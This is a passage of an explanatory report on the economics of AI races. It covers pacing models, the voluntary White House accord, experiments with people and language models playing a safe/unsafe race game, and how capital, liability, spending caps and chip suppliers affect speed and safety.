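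Faster safety research makes pacing easier. If safety advanced at nine tenths of top speed, the two cutoffs would fall to 1 and 2 per cent. But even in the bottom row of the table, pacing does not happen from every starting point. If the frontier is already far enough ahead of safety, the leader keeps racing because it would lose too much by waiting for safety to catch up.

This model, too, has only two firms. If a third firm cut into the others' profits as much as the second does, then by the same algebra the firms would gain nothing from racing together, since 20 − 10 − 10 is zero. Pacing could then be an equilibrium at any hazard, but racing would also remain an equilibrium at hazards up to 10 per cent. The difficulty would be getting all three firms to expect the same thing of each other.

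Hidden capabilities weaken this cooperation. Suppose a firm releases its new models only after a lag, and rivals see only what it releases. The firm can then race in secret, and by the time the others notice and start racing too, it has a lead that they never close. With the numbers above and a constant hazard over the threshold, pacing holds with a lag of up to 6 years if the hazard is 9 per cent a year. The limit falls to about 10 months at 6 per cent and 5 months at 5.5 per cent. Above 10 per cent, the lag makes no difference because secret racing is too dangerous to be profitable.

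Fudenberg and Koh suggest placing outside evaluators inside the companies to report on unreleased models. They name METR, which tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, as a candidate. The proposal is most useful when racing is only slightly worse than pacing, because that is when a short period of secrecy can undo cooperation.

### Pledges, audits and antitrust law

In September 2026, Amodei called for "pacing the frontier", which means slowing the development of AI capabilities so that safety research and institutions can catch up. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Hassabis and Elon Musk soon voiced support, as Fudenberg and Koh recount. More than 1,300 people signed a statement asking the American government to back an international effort to develop the tools needed for pacing. Critics replied that government intervention could mainly protect the leading companies.

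The White House Accord on Super Intelligence followed on 29 September. Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip supplier Nvidia signed it. It calls for four layers of oversight at each company: internal controls that monitor its models, an internal team that checks the controls, an outside auditor and an independent board committee. The accord is voluntary, with no penalties and no limit on how fast anyone develops AI.

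Gan concludes that the accord would not slow the race, because each lab would still gain as much from speed as before. Audits might lead labs to do more safety research, but the effect would be limited. If three racing labs each raised the safety share of their computing power from 5 to 25 per cent, they would respond by raising their capability research from 50 to 75 per cent, and the probability of catastrophe would fall from 75 to 54 per cent. With the same safety effort and a common rule on speed, the probability would be 4 per cent.

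Gan also calculates what happens if one of the three labs restrains itself and the other two choose their best response.

| Research share of the restrained lab | Response of the other two | Catastrophe, one lab restrained | Catastrophe, same limit for all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.06% | 35% | 57% | 6% |
| 5% | 44% | 65% | 40% |
| 10% | 46% | 68% | 52% |

When all three start at 50 per cent, a single lab's restraint achieves 27 to 30 per cent of what the same limit would achieve if it applied to everyone.

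When one lab holds back, its rivals might not slow down. They become more likely to win, which gives them more to lose in a catastrophe, but an extra month's lead also improves their odds by more than before. For small acts of restraint, Gan finds that rivals slow down only if the prize is more than N(N − 2) times what a lab keeps if it loses the race but survives, where N is the number of labs. That threshold is 3 for three labs, 8 for four and 15 for five. Gan assumes a ratio of 3, so with four labs, a little restraint by one would make the others speed up, unless they were already going as fast as they could.

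Gan's model looks much bleaker than *Racing to Ruin*, where one firm's stop can bring everyone to a halt. This is mainly because Gan's labs each choose one research share for the whole period and cannot respond to what they later see, while Fudenberg and Koh's firms can. A voluntary pledge to keep to a common speed would fail in Gan's model, because every lab would gain by breaking it and none could react. Which model fits depends largely on whether companies can observe each other's research and change course in time. The accord creates auditors who could provide some information about rivals' research, but it does not require them to publish their results.

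A limit that binds every company also raises a problem under competition law, since rivals would be agreeing to hold back a product. Even the accord carries some of this risk, because its signatories promise to "meet regularly to establish standards". Gan cites the law firm Crowell & Moring on the antitrust concerns this may raise. Justice Department guidance applies a rule of reason to qualifying joint ventures and standard-setting, which means weighing their benefits against the harm to competition instead of banning them outright.

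Gan thinks the law should distinguish a limit on research speed from an agreement on prices or output. A common limit on research speed would free up computing power to serve customers, but they would wait longer for better models. Gan's model doesn't include prices or demand, so Gan cannot use it to determine whether customers would gain overall, and does not claim that an antitrust exemption would be harmless.

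### People in a repeated race

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* reports an experiment that can test whether people match a rival's restraint. Researchers paired volunteers online and asked each to play a company in a technology race. In every round, both players chose Safe or Unsafe at the same time and then saw each other's choice. Safe moved a company forward by 1 step and Unsafe by 1.5. Players also earned more immediately by choosing Unsafe. Against a rival who chose Safe, a player who chose Unsafe earned 2.4 and the rival earned 0.6.

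Each race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20 per cent chance of ending after each one. The player in front at the end won 100 units, worth £2, and tied players split the prize. Only a player who won or tied could suffer a setback, which wiped out everything that player had earned in the race. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the player had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10, 60 or 90 per cent.

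The main analysis covered 338 people. After the first round, they chose Unsafe 64 per cent of the time when the maximum risk was 10 per cent, 55.8 per cent of the time when it was 60 per cent, and 56.4 per cent of the time when it was 90 per cent. The researchers had predicted that people would choose Unsafe less often at 90 per cent than at 60, and that their appetite for risk, measured with a choice between gambles, would predict how they played. The data supported neither prediction. The researchers added the 10 per cent version later, and its difference from the other two was only just statistically significant.

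The payoffs help to explain why so many people took risks. When the maximum risk of a setback is 90 per cent, two players who are always unsafe can expect about 7 units each, compared with 59 for two who are always safe. But one well-timed unsafe step is enough to beat a rival who is always safe. The player who takes it can expect about 97 units, because one unsafe round is a small share of the race and so carries only a small risk of a setback.

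The rival's previous move was the best predictor of a player's choice. In one version of the analysis, a rival's unsafe move more than doubled the odds that the player would choose Unsafe in the next round. Safe moves tended to bring safe replies, which is encouraging for mutual restraint, but the same pattern means that one company's haste can spread.

The evidence for the finding in the paper's title is weaker. When both players had just played safe, those who were behind chose Unsafe more often than those ahead, but the difference was statistically significant in only one of the two fullest versions of the analysis. After a player's own unsafe move, the estimates suggest the opposite, with those behind choosing Unsafe less often than those ahead. The researchers looked for these patterns only after their original predictions had failed, and they caution against interpreting them as causal.

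They also compared the results with an evolutionary model. One of the two experimenters, The Anh Han, had used this approach with other co-authors in earlier work on AI races. In such a model, players tend to copy others who earn more and sometimes try a strategy at random. The model has four strategies: always play safe, always play unsafe, start safe and then copy the rival's last move, or start unsafe and then copy it. When the maximum risk is 10 per cent, the most successful strategy is to always play unsafe. At 60 per cent it is to start unsafe and then copy, and at 90 per cent it is to start safe and then copy.

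In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) report that this model, at its main setting, predicts unsafe play at rates of 99.2, 98.0 and 1.9 per cent. The predicted drop comes between 60 and 90, where people's behaviour did not change. The experimenters got a closer fit by making copying almost random. In the fitted version, a player has a 62 per cent chance of copying someone who earned 50 units more, whereas random copying would give 50 per cent. The experimenters had also chosen the four strategies after seeing the data, so the fit is weak evidence that people reason this way.

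A small game like this can show how people respond to a rival when modest sums are at stake. It does not test whether fear of a shared catastrophe would restrain them, because players can lose only their own winnings. Players also cannot stop for good, make promises or hide what they are doing, so the experiment does not test the main mechanisms in Fudenberg and Koh's papers.

### Language models and larger races

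Pham and colleagues gave the same two-player game to seven language models and compared their first five rounds with the human data. People chose Unsafe 56 per cent of the time. The rate was 17 per cent for GPT-5-nano, 22 per cent for Claude Sonnet 5, 33 per cent for Claude Opus 5 and 54 per cent for GPT-5.4-nano, and it ranged from 73 to 83 per cent across the three Gemini models. Some models came close to the human average, but no model's play was as varied as people's. When the researchers sorted the races into eleven typical patterns, human play appeared in all of them and Claude Opus 5's in only two.

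The models also responded to different things. A rival's last move best predicted the choices of people and Claude Sonnet 5, but the gap between the companies mattered most for GPT-5-nano, and the maximum risk mattered most for two of the Gemini models. So a simulated race could turn out safe or reckless depending on which model played the companies.

It is also unclear how well the models understood the game. Pham and colleagues tested this in detail with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small model that was not one of the seven. It correctly answered 97 per cent of questions about the rules, but only 22 per cent of those that required updating the state of the race after a move. When they told it the payoff for each choice in the current round, its rate of unsafe play rose from 52 to 61 per cent, although the game had not changed.

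The researchers also ran races with three to five companies. GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 20 per cent of the time when it was leading or tied for the lead, 30 per cent in the middle and 33 per cent in last place. This fits the idea that companies take more risks when they fall behind. But when the prompt gave the company's executive a strong taste for risk, the order reversed, with leaders choosing Unsafe 63 per cent of the time and those in last place 50 per cent. GPT-5.4-nano chose Unsafe about 85 per cent of the time regardless of its position.

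Adding companies had no consistent effect on how often the models chose Unsafe. Even a clear effect would have been hard to interpret, because the experiment cannot separate the effect of more rivals from the effect of changed payoffs. In each round, the companies divide a fixed benefit of 4 according to their speed, and safety costs each safe company 1. If everyone is safe, each company earns 1 per round in a two-company race, earns nothing with four companies and loses 0.2 with five.

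## How outside capital changes speed, safety and who stays in

Unlike the companies in these experiments, real companies need investors, and the terms on which they raise money affect how fast they can go. We assume for now that the suppliers of capital are passive, meaning that they offer terms to each rival and ignore how those terms affect the race.

### Cheaper effort for one rival or for all

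In the share contest, cheap capital lowers a rival's cost per unit of effort. Let c be that cost and X the total effort of all the rivals. With a prize of 100, a rival adds effort until one more unit costs as much as it adds to the expected prize. At that point its chance of winning is

1 − cX/100.

The chances of the n active rivals add up to 1, so

X = 100 × (n − 1) / (sum of their unit costs).

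| Unit costs of Alder, Birch and Cedar | Total effort | Chances of winning, per cent | Expected profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | 66.7 | 33, 33, 33 | 11, 11, 11 |
| 0.5, 1, 1 | 80 | 60, 20, 20 | 36, 4, 4 |
| 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 133.3 | 33, 33, 33 | 11, 11, 11 |
| 0.5, 1, 1.5 | 66.7 | 67, 33, 0 | 44, 11, 0 |

When only Alder's cost halves, its effort rises from 22 units to 48, although its spending barely changes. Birch and Cedar each cut back from 22 units to 16. Halving everyone's cost doubles total effort and leaves each company's odds of winning unchanged, as it did with two companies. If every unit of effort adds some risk, cheap capital for all is much worse than cheap capital for Alder alone. But if the danger comes only from the fastest company, cheap capital for Alder alone is slightly worse, because Alder then reaches 48 units instead of the 44 that each company reaches when everyone's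 cost halves.

In the last row, Cedar drops out. A third rival stays in this contest only if its unit cost is below the sum of the other two rivals' unit costs, and Cedar's 1.5 equals that sum. If an investor brought Cedar's cost down to 1, Cedar would return with a one-in-five chance of winning, and total effort would rise from 66.7 to 80. Alder's effort would rise from 44 to 48 units and Birch's would fall from 22 to 16, so funding a straggler can speed up the leader.

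Outside capital can also let a company spend more than it has in the bank. Suppose all three companies have unit costs of 1 but only 15 each in the bank. Each spends everything, for a total of 45. If Alder alone finds unlimited funding, it spends about 25, which raises the total to 55 and its own chance of winning to 45 per cent. If all three find unlimited funding, each spends 22, as in the table's first row. They leave any further money in the bank, because spending it would cost more than it would add to the expected prize. Unlike a lower unit cost, which speeds up even a rich company, extra cash makes a difference only to a company that is short of it.

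### More money per firm, or more firms

The share contest leaves out safety. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that each divide scarce resources between speed and safety. Speed improves a firm's chance of reaching AGI first, while safety lowers the risk of an existential catastrophe ("doom" in the paper) but delays AGI's arrival.

In one race model, splitting a fixed pool of resources among more firms means more of the pool goes to speed, which raises the risk of doom once AGI arrives. Each firm expects to gain from AGI until the number of firms passes a critical point, after which firms still race although they expect AGI to leave them worse off. More resources per firm always bring AGI sooner, but whether they raise or lower the risk of doom depends on which side of that critical point the number of firms falls.

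A small invented example produces the same pattern. AGI is worth 100 to the firm that builds it, and every firm loses 100 if doom occurs. If the winner has put a share s of its resources into speed, it causes doom with probability s/2. A firm that worked alone and put everything into speed would take ten years on average to build AGI. Each firm discounts the future at 10 per cent a year.

Let d be the probability of doom when AGI arrives, and φ the value today of receiving 1 on that date. With N equal firms, each chooses its speed so that

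1 − 4d = φ × [(1 − d)/N − d].

The left side is the benefit of a little more speed, after allowing for the danger it adds. The bracket on the right is what each firm expects from AGI's arrival, which is its chance of the prize minus its loss from doom. Multiplied by φ, this is the value of a place in the race, which a firm gives up by finishing. (Lee and Wilde's firms face the same trade-off.)

| Firms | What each expects when AGI arrives | Probability of doom | The same, with ten times the resources per firm | Average time to AGI, before and after the increase |
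|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | +15 | 23% | 21% | 11 years; 14 months |
| 3 | 0 | 25% | 25% | 7 years; 8 months |
| 5 | −13 | 27% | 28% | 4 years; 4 months |

Extra money brings AGI nearer. With two firms, a place in the race is valuable and becomes more so as AGI approaches, so extra money gives each firm more to lose by cutting corners. With five firms, each expects AGI to leave it worse off, so extra money gives them less to lose by hurrying, and they put more into speed. The critical number of firms in this example is 2 plus the prize divided by the loss from doom, which equals three.

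The five firms keep racing because leaving would be worse. Each expects to lose about 9 in present value by staying, but about 19 by leaving while the others carried on as before, because it would still be exposed to the danger with no chance of the prize. Dziuda gives the same explanation in an account of the paper from the authors' school, UChicago Harris (2026). The authors think this may help explain why some AI executives warn of catastrophe while investing billions in development.

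In this model, splitting a fixed pool of resources among more firms raises both the share they put into speed and the probability of doom. A single firm with the combined resources of the two firms in the table's first row would put 37 per cent into speed, and the probability of doom would be 18 per cent. With the same total split between two firms, the figures would be 46 and 23 per cent, and with five firms they would be 53 and 27 per cent. In Polborn's earlier model, where players had no budget to divide, extra rivals made the race safer.

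Funding a new laboratory can therefore have the opposite effect on risk from enlarging an existing one. Dziuda suggests limiting the number of competitors and then supporting those that remain, so that they can work on both safety and new capabilities. UChicago Harris also reports that a publicly funded project that put safety first could make private competitors more cautious, and that rivals should slow down if one company credibly commits to doing so. In Gan's model, the rivals may speed up instead.

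In the example, danger depends only on how firms divide their resources, so shortening the race from years to months does no harm in itself. That conclusion is doubtful if safety also takes time. In Gan's calibration, half of ordinary safety learning requires only time, with no dedicated computing power. Money that shortens the race would then reduce how much anyone learns about safety before the most dangerous stage, even if every firm divided its resources as before.

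### Cheaper computing power

Much of the money raised for AI goes on computing power. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, ask what happens to safety when its price changes. In their model, each firm buys computing power and divides it between performance and safety. Its chance of winning is its share of the total performance. The odds that it avoids causing a disaster are proportional to

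(computing power for safety)^α / (performance)^θ,

and its performance is proportional to (computing power for performance)^β. The exponents α and β measure how quickly more computing power improves safety and performance. The exponent θ measures how much harder a system is to make safe as it becomes more capable.

If a firm buys k times as much computing power and keeps the same split, its odds of avoiding disaster are multiplied by k^(α − θβ). Cheaper computing power therefore makes equal firms safer when α is greater than θβ, and less safe when it is smaller. Jensen and colleagues find that this holds in equilibrium too, where firms can change the split. (They solved the model numerically for particular values and did not prove the result in general.)

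Suppose α and β are both one half, so the dividing line is θ = 1, and a firm with an 80 per cent chance of avoiding disaster quadruples its computing power. Its chance falls to 74 per cent if θ is 1.5 and rises to 85 per cent if θ is 0.5. Experiments support the assumption that performance follows a power law in computing power, but Jensen and colleagues found much less evidence about safety. They also do not estimate θ for real systems. It could even be negative in a market where only safe products perform well, and they give self-driving cars as a possible example.

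Subsidies to a single firm have less predictable effects. A large enough subsidy makes the probability of disaster arbitrarily small, provided that the firm would itself lose something in a disaster. Its competitors can no longer keep up, so it can spend its cheap computing power on safety instead of performance. A small subsidy can make disaster more likely, because the firm uses it to compete harder. Firms in the model cannot enter or leave the race, so the model may be a poor guide to subsidies large enough to drive competitors out.

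Which firm gets the subsidy also matters. If more capable systems are much harder to make safe, it is better to help the more productive firm, because helping the weaker one creates a close race in which both cut corners on safety. Jensen and colleagues also consider a firm that is more safety-conscious than its competitors, meaning that it believes safety is more expensive to achieve. Subsidising this firm usually helps if the difference in beliefs is large but often does harm if it is small, so an investor who backs a slightly more careful laboratory could make the race more dangerous.

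A supplier might try to avoid this problem by subsidising only safety work, but it would have to know how the firm uses the chips, because they can also speed up development and racers have a reason to divert them to it. Tan calls the time and computing power that safety takes up an "alignment tax" and treats the closure of safety teams at major laboratories as a sign that racers are minimising it. The closures fit that account, but they do not show that competition caused them.

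### Limits on spending

Limiting what each rival may spend can increase their total spending, so a limit may not slow a race that plentiful money speeds up. *Caps on Political Lobbying* (Che and Gale, 1998) shows how this can happen in a model where two lobbyists compete for a political favour. Neither gets back what they spend, and the one who spends more always wins.

Suppose the prize is worth 100 to Alder and 60 to Birch. Birch would make the same choices if it valued the prize at 100 but paid 1.67 for each unit of effort that costs Alder 1, so the difference could come from Alder's cheaper capital. Each company varies its spending at random, because a rival that knew the amount would spend slightly more. In equilibrium, Alder spends 30 on average and Birch 18. Birch spends nothing 40 per cent of the time because Alder is so hard to beat, and Alder wins 70 per cent of the contests.

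Now nobody may spend more than 29. Both companies spend exactly 29, because any less would lose for certain and a tie gives each an even chance. Total spending rises from an average of 48 to 58, since the limit stops Alder from scaring Birch off. For two companies with these values:

- a limit between 30 and 60 leaves average total spending at 48;
- a limit between 24 and 30 raises it;
- a limit below 24 reduces it.

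A third rival makes a spending limit more likely to raise total spending. Without a limit, only the two companies that value the prize most spend anything. Suppose the third company, Cedar, values it at 54. If nobody may spend more than 17, all three spend 17, because a one-in-three chance of winning is worth 18 even to Cedar. The total is then 51, compared with 48 without the limit. With the limit but without Cedar, it would be 34. Che and Gale point out that limits on research and development spending could likewise raise total spending and bring an innovation sooner.

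The result depends on the biggest spender always winning. In a share contest between the same two companies, Alder spends about 23 and Birch about 14. If each is limited to 20, Alder drops to 20, Birch adds less than 1, and the total falls from 37.5 to about 34.6. A limit on each company's spending is therefore more likely to work as intended if luck plays a large part in AI research.

There are two further reasons to doubt that limits usually backfire. First, a regulator rarely knows how much each rival values winning. Matějka, Onderstal and De Waegenaere (2002), in *The Effectiveness of Caps on Political Lobbying*, find that a lower limit can raise spending in some cases but always lowers the total expected before the rivals' valuations are known. Second, a limit must be rigid to raise spending. Todd Kaplan and David Wettstein showed that a limit has no effect if rivals can exceed it at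 a cost that rises smoothly with the excess, as Che and Gale (2006) report in a reply to their critics. A company that can pay a small fine for a slightly larger training run faces this kind of limit.

### Liability, debt and instalments

Two companies with the same amount of money may behave differently if they raised it in different ways. The arguments below are standard ones from corporate finance, applied to invented numbers.

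Under limited liability, shareholders can lose what they put into a company but do not have to pay its remaining debts. Suppose Alder is deciding whether to race while Birch is careful. In the example from the beginning of this report, racing alone raises Alder's expected prize by 25, but it also brings a 10 per cent chance of an accident for which Alder would owe 400 in damages. If Alder had to pay in full, the expected cost would be 40, so it would be careful. If Alder is worth only 150 and its shareholders owe nothing more, the expected cost is 15, so it races.

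Limited liability matters most for accidents that cause more damage than the company's assets can cover but leave courts and claimants alive to seek compensation. It has little bearing on a catastrophe that kills the shareholders too, because nobody would be left to collect damages. Stricter liability law can therefore do little to prevent such a catastrophe directly, though it could discourage risky habits that also lead to smaller accidents.

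Debt can encourage a company to take risks even when nobody besides its shareholders and lenders would be harmed. Suppose careful development would bring in 80 for certain, while racing would bring in either 140 or nothing, with equal chances. Racing is worth 70 on average, so a company without debt should be careful. Now suppose the company owes lenders 60. Its shareholders keep 20 if it is careful, but racing gives them an even chance of keeping 80, which is worth 40 on average. The lenders' expected repayment falls from 60 to 30 if the company races.

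Lenders who expect this can charge more interest, demand security or forbid certain uses of the money. Debt affects risk most when a company is close to being unable to pay, since its shareholders then have little left to lose. Debt can also slow research. Interest falls due whether or not a company has built AGI, so a company with large payments may have to use more of its chips to serve paying customers.

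One company's debt can affect its rivals as well. In the assurance game with an expected loss of 40, Alder should hold back only if it thinks the chance that Birch will be careful is above 62.5 per cent. If Alder learns that Birch has borrowed heavily and can repay only by winning, it may put that chance below 62.5 per cent, and then both companies race even though only Birch has a debt problem.

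Investors in young companies often pay in instalments and release each one only when the company reaches an agreed goal. Suppose finishing the project is worth 100 to Alder, and racing brings a 5 per cent chance of losing everything. If its funding is secure, being careful is worth 100 and racing is worth 95, so Alder is careful. But suppose the next instalment depends on reaching a technical goal by a certain date, which Alder would manage 60 per cent of the time if careful and 90 per cent of the time if it races. Being careful is then worth 60 and racing about 86, so Alder races even if it has no rivals.

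Instalments also let investors stop paying for a project that has become too dangerous, if they can see the danger. An investor could make the next payment depend on a safety test, either alone or together with a capability goal. But a company has little reason to accept the test if it can raise the same money elsewhere without one.

### A friendly third country

The suppliers so far have dealt with companies, but research on trade and military spending may offer a comparison for states. *Arming in the Global Economy* (Garfinkel, Syropoulos and Yotov, 2019) studies two adversaries that contest a resource such as oil or land. Each adversary's share depends on its arms, and a larger share lets it produce more goods.

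If the two adversaries trade with each other, each has a reason to arm less, because seizing more of the contested resource leaves the other with less to make exports from and so raises the price of those imports. Trade with a friendly third country has the opposite effect if the two adversaries sell it the same kind of goods. In that case, seizing more of the resource reduces the other adversary's output and raises the price of one's own exports. Each adversary then arms more than it would without trade, and both can end up worse off when the ordinary gains from trade are small.

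Garfinkel and colleagues looked for this pattern in data on 64 countries from 1986 to 1997, using a published list of pairs of countries that regarded each other as rivals. They compared changes in military spending with changes in exports, allowing for lasting differences between countries and for worldwide trends. For a country with rivals, a 10 per cent increase in exports to friendly countries was associated with about 2.1 per cent more military spending, while the same increase in exports to rivals was associated with about 1.2 per cent less.

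Because military spending may affect trade, Garfinkel and colleagues used past exports and the exports predicted by distance, population and similar factors. The estimated effects kept their direction and grew to about 6 per cent more and 2 per cent less military spending. The results are still only suggestive. Among countries with no rivals, 10 per cent more exports went with about 1.7 per cent more military spending in the main comparison, close to the figure for exports to friends. The theory does not explain this, and trade may go with higher military spending for reasons unrelated to rivalry.

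The closest parallel in AI is a third country that buys AI services from both American and Chinese companies. The mechanism would apply there only if the two sides offered similar services and competed for a scarce input that limits how much each can sell, such as chips from the same factories. A side that won more chips would then weaken its competitor and raise the price of its own services. The effect shrinks as the third country's own goods become better substitutes for the adversaries' goods, and disappears if the adversaries are too small to affect world prices.

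A country that sells chips or electricity to both sides is a different case because it directly supplies the means of racing. Garfinkel and colleagues expect that letting the friendly country trade arms with both adversaries could strengthen their result, but they did not model this. Unlike arms in the model, which only take resources away from production, AI development produces something to sell. The model also omits any shared catastrophe that might give the adversaries or the friendly country a reason to hold back.

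## Why a supplier sells to one side, to both or to neither

The suppliers discussed so far sell to anyone who pays the going price. A chip maker or an energy-rich state may instead choose its customers and offer them different terms. Economists have studied that choice mostly in the arms trade and in auctions, so most of the examples below apply their results to AI companies.

### Arming both sides

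*War profiteering* (Vesperoni, 2014) models an arms dealer who cares only about money and can sell to both sides of a dispute over a resource. The dealer offers each side a quantity at a price, and each side accepts or refuses. The more weapons one side has, the larger its share of the resource and the smaller the other's.

Suppose the dealer sells chips, and two companies, Alder and Birch, are competing for a prize of 100. If they have equal numbers of chips, or none, each expects to win 50. If only one has chips, it expects 75 and the other expects 25. When the dealer sells only to Alder, Alder will pay up to 25, because the chips raise its expected winnings from 50 to 75. When the dealer also sells to Birch, Alder will still pay up to 25, because it expects 50 with chips and only 25 without them. Birch will pay the same, so the dealer collects 50. After paying, each company expects to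 have 25, half of what it would expect if neither had bought chips.

Vesperoni proves that selling to both sides is the better choice whenever the two shares always add up to the whole prize. Supplying both equally then earns twice the profit of supplying one. The dealer therefore sells to both if the goods cost little enough to make, to neither if they cost too much, and never to just one. In the example, the dividing line is a production cost of 25 for each company's chips.

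The result can fail when part of the prize may go to somebody else. Suppose Cedar gets its chips elsewhere and takes whatever Alder and Birch do not win, while Alder or Birch would win nothing without chips. The dealer now earns most by helping its customers take as much as possible from Cedar. In one of Vesperoni's formulas, a buyer's share is its own strength divided by the buyers' combined strength plus 1, where the 1 stands for Cedar. If the dealer has four units to sell, its customers win the following shares of the prize:

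| How strength grows with chips | Alder gets all four | Alder and Birch get two each |
|---|---|---|
| As the square root | 67% | 74% |
| As the square | 94% | 89% |

So the dealer supplies both rivals when each extra chip adds less strength than the last, and only one when each adds more. A race where only a very large cluster can train a leading model might be closer to the bottom row.

Selling to one side can also earn the dealer the most if the rivalry between the buyers helps Cedar. In another of Vesperoni's formulas, each of the three starts with a third of the prize. Four units sold to Alder alone raise its share to 45 per cent, so it pays about 12 for them. If both companies buy four units, their shares each fall to 14 per cent. A company that refused while the other bought would have 9 per cent, so each pays only about 5, and the dealer earns less from selling twice as many units.

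A shared hazard can have the same effect because it may destroy the prize. In the example with two companies, suppose the chance of losing the prize is 10 per cent if one of them has chips and 40 per cent if both do. Selling to Alder alone then brings in 17.5, compared with 15 from selling to both. If the chance with both supplied were only 20 per cent, selling to both would bring in 35. The dealer does not care about the hazard itself, but it affects the dealer's choice because buyers pay less for a prize that may not survive. Vesperoni similarly cautions that assuming shares add up to the whole suits an arms race better than a war, which may damage what the two sides are fighting over.

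Vesperoni also collects historical cases of suppliers dealing with both sides. The gunmakers of Liège armed both Spain and the Dutch rebels. In the 1880s the Swedish firm Nordenfelt sold early submarines to both Greece and the Ottoman Empire. Other suppliers provided labour or money. German mercenaries served both sides in the Italian wars of the sixteenth century, and Barings, a London bank, handled Britain's debt during the Napoleonic Wars while lending the United States the money to buy Louisiana from France. These cases show that suppliers sometimes deal with both sides but not how often, because Vesperoni chose the cases for that feature.

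### Payment for not selling

In Vesperoni's model, the offer to Birch stays the same if Alder refuses its own. The seller has more power in *How (Not) to Sell Nuclear Weapons* (Jehiel, Moldovanu and Stacchetti, 1996). It owns a single item and announces beforehand who will get it and what everyone will pay, depending on which buyers take part. It can therefore warn Alder that Birch will get the item if Alder refuses. Alder cannot avoid this by staying out of the sale, because it would still be affected by Birch having the item.

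Suppose that owning the item is worth v to each company and that a rival's owning it costs L. The model has only one item, but the same reasoning extends to a supplier with enough for both:

- Selling to both earns 2v. Each company pays v, because its rival will have the item whether or not it buys.
- An exclusive sale earns v + L. Alder pays v for the item and L to keep it from Birch.
- Withholding from both earns 2L. Each company pays L to stop a sale to the other.

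| | Sell to both | Sell to one | Sell to neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| v = 10, L = 6 | **20** | 16 | 12 |
| v = 4, L = 6 | 8 | 10 | **12** |

The supplier sells to both companies when v is larger than L and to neither when v is smaller. An exclusive sale always earns the average of what the other two options earn, so it is never strictly the best choice. Whichever option the supplier picks, a company that pays ends up 6 worse off than if the supplier had never existed, because the supplier can threaten to sell to the rival and raise the price until the company is no better off paying than letting the rival have the item.

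In a pure contest for a fixed prize, one company's gain is the other's loss, so v and L are equal, as in the first example with chips, where both were 25. If that dealer could make such threats, all three options would bring in 50, and it would do best to sell nothing and save the cost of making the chips. Ordinary commercial uses for the chips raise v, which favours selling to both. A shared hazard lowers v and raises L, which favours selling to neither.

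Extra rivals can also change the supplier's best choice. Jehiel and colleagues find that the seller should sell the item only if it is worth more to the buyer than the harm it does to everyone else. With v at 10 and L at 6, selling to Alder is worthwhile when Birch is the only rival, but not when Cedar would also lose 6. If the supplier has enough for all three companies, supplying everyone earns 30. Withholding from everyone earns 36, because each company pays 12 to keep the item from both of its rivals. This assumes that a second well-supplied rival does as much harm as the first, which is doubtful when only one company can win.

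A supplier rarely knows exactly what its customers want or fear. Jehiel and colleagues give an example with two buyers, in which each buyer's value for the item and the harm its ownership would do to the other buyer are equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. Under the most profitable scheme, the seller sells only if a buyer values the item at 3/4 or more, so it keeps the item 56 per cent of the time. Even a buyer with no chance of getting the item pays 3/8, and the seller earns 1.11 on average. If ownership harmed nobody, the seller would sell whenever a buyer valued the item above 1/2 and would earn about 0.42 on average.

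The title refers to Ukraine, which had 176 intercontinental missiles on its soil when the Soviet Union broke up. Ukraine agreed to give up its nuclear weapons. The United States promised it hundreds of millions of dollars, and Jehiel and colleagues assume that Russia cancelled about $900 million of its debts. The parallel with two rival buyers is loose, because both powers feared a sale to a third country, and neither wanted the missiles or feared that the other would buy them.

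Buyers could also refuse together, so that the seller gets nothing and nobody is harmed by a sale. But if Alder and Birch both stay out, either can gain by returning and buying the item for slightly less than it is worth. Jehiel and colleagues find that joint refusals therefore break down unless the buyers can pay each other to stick to them. Even then, a seller who foresees the agreement can design a sale that tempts some buyers to break it.

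### Why the supplier must keep its word

These payments depend on the supplier being able to commit to its promises. Suppose again that v is 4 and L is 6, and that Alder and Birch have each paid the supplier 6 to sell to neither of them. Each would still pay 4 for the item. If each item costs 1 to make, the supplier can earn another 6 by breaking its promise and selling to both. Companies that expect this will not pay the supplier to withhold the item. An exclusive sale has the same weakness, because after Alder has paid 10, the supplier can still sell to Birch for 4.

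If the item costs 5 to make, the supplier has no reason to break its promise, but Alder can refuse to pay because the supplier would lose money by carrying out its threat to sell to Birch for 4. If the production cost is low, the threat is believable but the promise is not, at least in a single deal with no binding contract. The supplier then sells to both for 4 each, as in Vesperoni's basic case.

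Jehiel and colleagues assume that the seller can commit fully. Ukraine could make its promise not to sell believable by destroying its missiles. A chip maker can always produce more chips next year, so customers could rely on its promise only if it were bound by an enforceable contract or had a reputation it did not want to lose.

### Profit and strategy in the arms trade

Governments that export arms also have political aims. *Hawks and Vultures*, by Ferrali and Londregan, uses data on the arms trade from 1950 to 2020 to sort exporters into "vultures", which give more weight to profit, and "hawks", which give more weight to strategy. One clue is whether a country supplied both parties to a conflict. The paper then models possible reasons for the differences, such as the strategic harm from a sale and the savings from making several products together, and compares French and American policy.

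Vesperoni similarly reasons that a seller with political aims would arm only the side it prefers, so selling to both suggests a profit motive. The Iran–Iraq war shows why this is only a rough guide. The figures below, from the declassified CIA assessment *Iran-Iraq* (1984), show arms agreements from September 1980 to the end of 1983 in millions of dollars.

| Supplier | Sales to Iran | Sales to Iraq |
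|---|---|---|
| China | 502 | 3,822 |
| Soviet Union | 239 | 3,195 |
| Eastern Europe | 398 | 3,212 |
| Italy | 210 | 2,534 |
| South Korea | 275 | 423 |
| United Kingdom | 189 | 268 |
| France | 3 | 4,854 |
| North Korea | 987 | none listed |

A supplier can arm both sides of a war for strategic reasons or one side for money. More than a dozen countries sold arms to both sides in the Iran-Iraq War. The CIA attributed China's sales to a new policy of supplying anyone who could pay in hard currency, which fits the profit motive. The Soviet Union also sold to both, but its reasons were partly political. It backed Iraq while selling a little to Iran, and letting its allies sell more, to keep some connection with Tehran. France sold almost entirely to Iraq and had commercial reasons to do so. Iraq owed it more than $4 billion, and European press reports treated a $4 billion Saudi order as a reward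 for French support.

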